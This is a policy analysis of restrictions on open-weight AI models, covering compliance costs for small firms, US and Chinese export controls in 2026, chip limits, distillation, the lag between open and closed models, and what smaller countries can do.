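Reliable figures on this are scarce. The Open Source Initiative expects restrictions on open models to burden the leading laboratories less than the startups and established businesses that use those models. In a July letter quoted by the Atlantic Council, founders and small companies called a ban on foreign models a "tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. The respondents belonged to Y Combinator's network of startups, so the share among small businesses in general is probably lower. The newsletter Interconnects AI warns that losing Chinese models would "demolish" a new American industry of companies that host and fine-tune open models.

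The burden on a small firm depends on which rule it has to follow. Suppose a company with five employees fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on leases and sells the result to letting agents. Under present EU rules it does not become the model's provider, so its main tasks are to read the licence, meet any rules for the finished product and keep a record of what it did. That might take a few days. Its duties grow if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may distribute or use the model. According to the European Commission, a company that takes such a model from outside the EU and sells a product containing it in the EU becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train, which may be impossible.

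A ban on the company's chosen model would cost it more. Fine-tuning a replacement would cost perhaps another $70 per attempt, but checking that it works would be expensive. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes that a business may have tested a model against hundreds of its own cases, and would have to repeat the work if the model changed. Even DoorDash, with far more engineers, thought one embedded model could take months to replace. A long notice period would greatly reduce this cost, but a government acting against an urgent danger could not offer one.

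The most expensive option would be to require a safety review of every modified model. If a review cost $10,000, the company would pay about 140 times what it spent on computing, and it might need another review every month for a newly fine-tuned version. At that price, reviewing the 100,000 or more models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen would cost at least $1 billion, nearly all of it for models that pose no danger. Most hobbyists and many small firms would stop publishing their work or ignore the rule.

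A government could get more safety for less money by making hosts responsible for the checks. A host already has staff, customer records and a contract with each user, and it can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The host could ask for a review only when a customer's training data touched on listed subjects such as virology or software exploits. A company training a model on its leases would upload its data, pass an automatic check and pay almost nothing. But someone could avoid the check by training a model on virology papers at home, if the model was small enough.

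## Whether one country's release rules matter when others publish

If the United States restricts a model, people who wanted it can often use a Chinese one instead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that a ban on American open-weight releases would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they would build on whatever was still free. The country that supplied it would profit and gain lasting influence over security and standards.

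The argument holds only if users can find a substitute that does what they need. A firm that summarises contracts can probably find one in an afternoon, but a gang that wants the world's best model for breaking into networks can't, as long as open models trail closed ones at hacking. Restricting a model with a new and dangerous ability can therefore be useful for a few months, even if restricting an ordinary one would only send customers abroad.

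### GLM-5.2 and the OpenRouter figures

The best-known test of the argument is the order that arrived on the evening of 12 June 2026 and took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe what followed and think none of it was a coincidence. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and promised customers access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls.

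The order may have affected when these models came out and how their makers advertised them. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had it nearly ready when the order was issued, and would have released it that summer regardless of what the US government did.

The usage figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came near the end of that period and lasted 18 days. It covered two models that had been on sale since 9 June, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The three companies' combined share was falling by an average of about 4.4 percentage points a month, so at that pace it would have fallen between two and three points during the 18 days without the order.

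Price explains more of the decline. Dawn itself says the rising cost of closed models was already driving users to open ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June.

OpenRouter's figures also measure tokens rather than spending. If a company sends 60% of its tokens to an open model and 40% to a closed one that costs 30 times as much per token (the largest difference the House committees reported), only about 5% of its spending goes to the open model. A business can move most of its routine work to a Chinese model and still pay an American company for the hard problems.

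The order may have had a slower effect on trust. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told Dawn that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said that large companies no longer buy from only one AI developer. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing OpenRouter's daily figures before 12 June, during the outage and after Fable returned on 1 July. If customers left during the outage and stayed away although prices had not changed, the order probably reduced trust in American companies somewhat.

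The summer's events give the substitution argument some support, but they mostly show customers switching for lower prices. They also involved a closed model that the government withdrew. If Washington stopped American developers from publishing weights, users of those developers' open models would find it easier to switch, because they already know how to run a downloaded model and Chinese developers publish many similar ones.

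### Xi's July speech and the case for openness in Beijing

The substitution argument also depends on other countries continuing to publish model weights. China matters most, and its government has never promised to allow every release.

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees with some listeners who took this as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk, and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The first of the four views Xi offered on international AI development was about openness and shared benefit, but the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017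 government plan, which predates today's language models.

Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China (2026). The options went as far as barring public release.

China has several reasons to keep weights open. Webster lists goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies, and attention that helps startups attract investors and staff. Cheap open models also undercut the American companies that benefit from Washington's chip controls. Publishing weights helps a developer that is short of computing power, too. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot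 had to turn away.

Webster points out that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risk of K3 and GLM-5.2 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, since the state already monitors the platforms where they would have to organise. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to do so.

Past Chinese policy suggests that more control is coming. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they feel technologically behind and reassert control when they feel strong. But they thought a weak economy would make Beijing harder to predict, because it gives leaders a reason to keep helping companies grow. By August 2026, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw officials converging on a compromise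 in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

### The Commerce Ministry's October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. News reports often call the draft an export ban, but most of the AI entries would require a licence and only six would forbid exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the entries that matter most for models:

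| Proposed treatment | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| No export | AI that generates and mutates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| No export | High-performance AI agents for use in those same sensitive settings |
| No export | Models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category |
| Licence needed | AI that finds software flaws, above stated benchmarks |
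| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category |
| Licence needed | The weights, source code and architecture of the most advanced models |

Under the draft, a model would count as one of the most advanced if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, since the largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models had enough parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking test would be harder to avoid. The draft names no ranking body, and a top-ten place for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency might be enough.

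Whether publishing weights would count as an export depends on the timing. Suppose Alibaba builds a model with 5 trillion parameters, the lower end of a range it announced in September, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Commerce Ministry's published answers to journalists suggest the following treatment:

- Alibaba could sell foreigners access through an API without a licence.
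- It would need a licence to give the weights to a bank in Singapore.
- It would also need one to install the model on its own servers in Singapore, but could get it automatically.
- It would need a licence to publish the weights for everyone, again with automatic approval.
- Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer apply to them.

The ministry therefore seems to regard publication as an export that it will normally allow. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could proceed as soon as the company had registered them. Under American law, by contrast, a developer can post weights without telling anyone. An automatic licence would hardly slow a release, but officials could start refusing licences for particular models without writing a new rule.

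One part of the draft is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns that this duty applies now, while the exemptions and automatic licences are still proposals. The public comment period ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

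The registration rule does not mention open releases, but ChinaTalk notes that the form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to them. Companies seem to have read it that way. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing models, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered the open release of some recent and forthcoming models. So the government now learns of some releases in advance, though these two cases give no sign that it has blocked any.

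### What the state required and what companies chose

Several Chinese developers have become more cautious than current rules require. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their newest models' offensive hacking abilities before release.

| Step | Who decided | Status |
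|---|---|---|
| Registration before exporting listed AI technology | The state | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Licences for the weights of the most advanced models | The state | Draft |
| Ban on exporting AI for certain cyberattacks | The state | Draft |
| Security review of GLM-5.3, with warnings to organisations about flaws in their systems | Z.ai | Done before it published the weights in August |
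| Flagship Qwen without weights | Alibaba | Reported in November |
| Weaker hacking abilities in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tencent and Moonshot | Reported in November |
| Policy for withholding the strongest models | DeepSeek | Published in December |

The companies were not entirely free in these choices. Alibaba and Z.ai had both met the Commerce Ministry to discuss limits on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release. A developer that expects a ban on exporting AI for cyberattacks also has a good reason to make its next model worse at cyberattacks. But Alibaba has a commercial motive too, because it runs a large cloud business and customers who can't download its best model have to use the hosted version.

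The difference between a requirement and a choice matters to the United States because a company can reverse its own choice whenever a competitor gains on it. Alibaba, for example, might publish its next flagship model if Moonshot took too many of its users. A licensing rule would be harder to escape, but Beijing could loosen it just as quickly.

Still, these steps weaken the claim that a restriction in one country is useless because China will publish everything. Chinese developers continue to publish large models, but they have begun to hold back some of the abilities that worry the US government. Very few countries have companies that can train a model near the frontier. If both the United States and China kept an ability out of published weights, people who wanted it would have few other sources for some time.

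### Chips and distillation

A government that can't stop a foreign developer from publishing can try to slow the training that comes first. The United States does this by restricting sales of advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American technology.

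The evidence that export controls delay open releases is mostly indirect. China's largest training runs are a fifth of the threshold size in its own draft rule, and Moonshot could not serve all its customers. Chinese companies are also short of money, which would limit them even without the controls. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the export controls have backfired. Over three years of tightening restrictions, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed, and Chinese developers learned to do more with fewer chips. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips. But the gap might have narrowed faster if China had been able to buy any chip it wanted, so the narrowing doesn't prove that the controls failed.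 Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad have also weakened the controls, so their record doesn't show what well-enforced controls could do.

The latest American rule is meant to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, but its effects will take time to appear. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) explains that data centres already renting them more than the permitted amount have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Models released before then may have relied heavily on computing that the rule will later restrict.

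Chip controls may also encourage the publication they are meant to delay. Cheung and Wang describe Chinese support for open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage of computing power. A company with plenty of chips can sell access to its model worldwide, while one without them gains more by letting others run its model. The controls could therefore lead to fewer strong Chinese models but make each one more likely to be open.

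Distillation partly makes up for the shortage of computing power. American developers can watch for and close accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but they can't stop distillation entirely while they sell access, especially when the buyer uses a proxy service or a false account.

It is hard to say how much a crackdown on distillation would slow open releases, because developers seldom disclose how much of their training data came from a rival's models. Distillation would matter more to a Chinese laboratory copying a skill it could not yet produce than to one that had found its own improvements. A crackdown would also strain relations with China, which now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

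### How long the lag is

If other countries publish model weights, restrictions on closed models can delay wider access to similar capabilities only for as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Estimates of this lag differ mainly because they compare different things.

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models on a general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
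| Open and closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models at hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Open and closed models on benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models on benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese and American models across dozens of tests, December 2026 | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

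Leading Chinese founders have suggested a much longer lag of about two years, which Cheung and Wang attribute to a shortage of computing power. Founders who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, and the tests don't support so large a figure. But benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model that does well on exam questions and badly on long, untidy jobs. Six months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag in hacking ability.

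Most of these comparisons start from the date a closed model is released to the public. The developer may have had a model with the same ability for some time before that, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A government could therefore get more warning if companies told it about their unreleased models. People without expensive hardware wait longer, until a smaller model can do the same thing.

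### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (April 2025) that the first model with a new ability is expensive to build, but that matching it soon becomes cheap enough for many others. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Stopping the spread for good would take very intrusive control over computing. Toner would instead treat the first model as a warning and use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

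The rival approach is to treat dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month earlier by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights to keep them from terrorists. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the comparison with enriched uranium because hundreds of millions of people use commercial models, and a government can't lock those models away without harming the users.

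The limited release of Mythos Preview gave some defenders a buffer. For about five months, until an open Zhipu model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the organisations Anthropic had selected could find and fix flaws with a tool most attackers lacked. Their customers who installed the fixes also benefited.

Many organizations would not have used the extra time. The Greek government body that Vapor Panda broke into had apparently left its access keys unchanged since 2022, and another five months would not have helped it. The main practical objection to relying on buffers is that the time is worth little unless somebody uses it. A government could prepare by deciding in advance who gets early access and who pays to update systems at hospitals and small utilities, so that work could start as soon as a closed model showed the new ability.

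The objection is more serious in biology, where six months is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. That might be enough time to tighten screening of DNA orders, if the law already allowed it. For a model that could help a novice start a pandemic, supporters of the nuclear approach have the better case, because society could not adapt before the weights were published. But their approach would still need China's cooperation, or some way to keep Chinese developers from reaching the same ability.

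Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if people will use whichever open model is best, the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority. Businesses would then have less reason to choose a riskier foreign model. Criminals would still choose whichever model suited them, so the policy would do more to secure ordinary products than to prevent deliberate attacks.

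### The September summit

President Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September for a summit at which the two governments discussed setting up a dialogue on AI, which they planned to start in November. In a Trivium China podcast recorded a few days later, the host Andrew Polk said it was unclear exactly what the dialogue would involve. Open weights do not seem to have been a prominent topic. As the summit opened, Hedlin wrote that the question of what Washington should do about them had received surprisingly little attention in a month full of debate about AI safety.

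Washington and Beijing see the problem differently. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology research at Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the danger. When Amodei called for American laboratories to slow down, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed it as a "self-serving bid for profit". American officials see distillation as theft, while Beijing sees the campaign against it as an attempt to keep China behind.

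A narrower agreement looks more realistic. The Commerce Ministry justified its October draft partly by citing the risk that malicious groups outside any government's control could obtain AI for cyberattacks, and said China wanted to work with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI. The two governments could agree to test for the same few abilities before a release, or to warn each other when a model showed one of them. Neither would have to reveal its best model or slow its research.

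Warnings would require trust that may not exist. Trivium thinks a major security incident is the one thing likely to turn Beijing against open releases. But based on China's handling of COVID-19, Trivium expects the government to shut off access rather than share what happened. The United States might then not learn that a model was dangerous until Chinese developers stopped publishing its successors.

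### Countries that build on other people's weights

Countries without a frontier developer depend on decisions made in both Washington and Beijing. Singapore's national model and K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. By Trivium's count, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese model. These countries chose open weights partly for independence, since nobody else can switch off a copy they run themselves.

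That independence has limits. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the October draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. If China stopped publishing, Singapore could keep running its current model but would need another base for its next one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) raises the same worry about India, where businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen can't be sure what they will be able to download or use commercially next year.

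China may also offer better access to countries that cooperate with it. Its Commerce Ministry promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once sold to developing countries. Malaysia describes Chinese open models as "something you can control". But a country that adopts them also needs chips, data centres and other components, which cost far more and which Chinese companies are eager to sell.

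AnJie Broad notes that exports of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need case-by-case approval from Washington. Rio de Janeiro can download Qwen without permission, but a Brazilian data centre generally needs US government approval to get the most advanced American chips to run it.

A smaller country can reduce these risks without training a frontier model. It can keep copies of the weights it uses and the software needed to run them, and test important services on models from at least two countries. It can also train its own engineers to adapt a new base model. This would cost much less than developing a national model from scratch, though the country would still fall behind if both China and the United States stopped publishing their best weights.
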